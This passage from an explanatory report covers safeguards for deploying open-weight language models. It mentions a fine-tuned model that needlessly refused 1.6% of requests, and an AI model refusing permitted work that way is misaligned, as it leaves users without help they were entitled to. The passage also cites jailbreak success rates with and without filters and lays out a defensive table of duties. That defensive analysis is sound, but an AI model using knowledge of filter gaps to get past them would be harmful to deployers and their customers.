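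Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if the three companies were unconnected. Microsoft and Cisco are partners in an alliance that NVIDIA announced in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, which argues that safety depends more on identity checks, permissions, guardrails and logs than on whether weights are open. In December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of testing tools developed with Microsoft and other alliance members, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). Cisco's contributions include tools for tracing a model's origin, according to ITHome's *助力 AI 管控*, so Cisco now covers the subject its earlier list left out.

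The case for layered safeguards also has support from outside these companies. Young's results show why a deployer shouldn't rely on one filter, and limits on refunds would be sensible for a human employee too. A buyer should be more cautious about claims of how much a particular product helps, and should ask for results on attacks the supplier hasn't seen.

### When a safer default is worth more than configurability

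If the broadband company had ten employees and no security staff, it should choose a model with strong built-in safeguards, preferably from a host that also runs filters. A small company may set up a filter badly or not notice when it stops working. On Cisco's figures, losing the filter that stops 80% of otherwise successful attacks would raise the success rate from 17.4% to 87.0% for Llama, but only from 5.2% to 25.9% for Gemma. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told reporters that companies hosting a model themselves want to know that it behaves reasonably by default.

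The company would lose little by choosing the safer model. Broadband customers rarely ask about malware or poisons, so the model would refuse few legitimate questions. The company should still check that the model can do the job, because a one-billion-parameter model like Gemma might misunderstand customers too often to be useful.

Configurability is more useful to a deployer whose ordinary work resembles misuse, such as the malware analyst's employer, provided it has staff who can build and test replacements for the safeguards it relaxes. It also lets a company add protections when it needs stricter rules than the developer's. Alice describes how Inflection AI fine-tuned an NVIDIA model to flatter users less and to avoid encouraging unhealthy attachment over long conversations. Inflection's alignment score rose by 30%, and the model unnecessarily refused 1.6% of requests. These figures come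 from a supplier.

Most companies need both refusals trained into the model and rules specific to their business. The refusals can help prevent a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, which a refund rule wouldn't do. But the company still needs that rule to prevent refunds to the wrong person, because no developer trains a general model to recognise that mistake.

### Duties in three kinds of deployment

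The table assigns each task to the party that can see the problem and change the outcome. A fine-tuned model may run on the deployer's own machines or on a host's, so the duties in its column add to those in the other columns. Contracts can shift some of these tasks to another party, and the law may assign others differently.

| Safeguard | Self-hosted | Provider-hosted | Extra duties for a fine-tuned model |
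|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | Developer publishes test results; deployer chooses | Host passes on the results; deployer chooses | Modifier tells deployers what it changed |
| Proof of origin | Developer signs; deployer verifies | Host verifies and tells the deployer which version it runs | Modifier signs the new version and names the original |
| Testing | Deployer tests the complete product | Host tests its service; deployer tests the complete product | Modifier runs the same tests before and after each change |
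| System prompt | Deployer writes it | Deployer writes it within the host's rules | Deployer checks that the model still follows it |
| Filters | Outside supplier maintains the guardrail; deployer sets the policy and runs it | Host runs general filters; deployer adds its own policy | Deployer measures missed attacks and false alarms again |
| Tool permissions | Deployer sets and enforces them | Deployer sets and enforces them | Deployer tests every tool again |
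| Rate limits | Deployer limits each end user | Host limits each deployer; deployer limits each end user | None |
| Logs | Deployer records chats, verdicts and tool calls | Host records use of its service; deployer records chats and tool calls | Deployer records which version gave each reply |
| Human review | Deployer reviews alarms and large transactions | Deployer does the same; host reviews abuse of its service | Deployer samples more chats after each change |
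| Incident response | Deployer disables tools, restores an earlier version and informs the developer | Host suspends accounts or the model; deployer disables tools and informs customers | Modifier keeps earlier versions and warns everyone it supplied |
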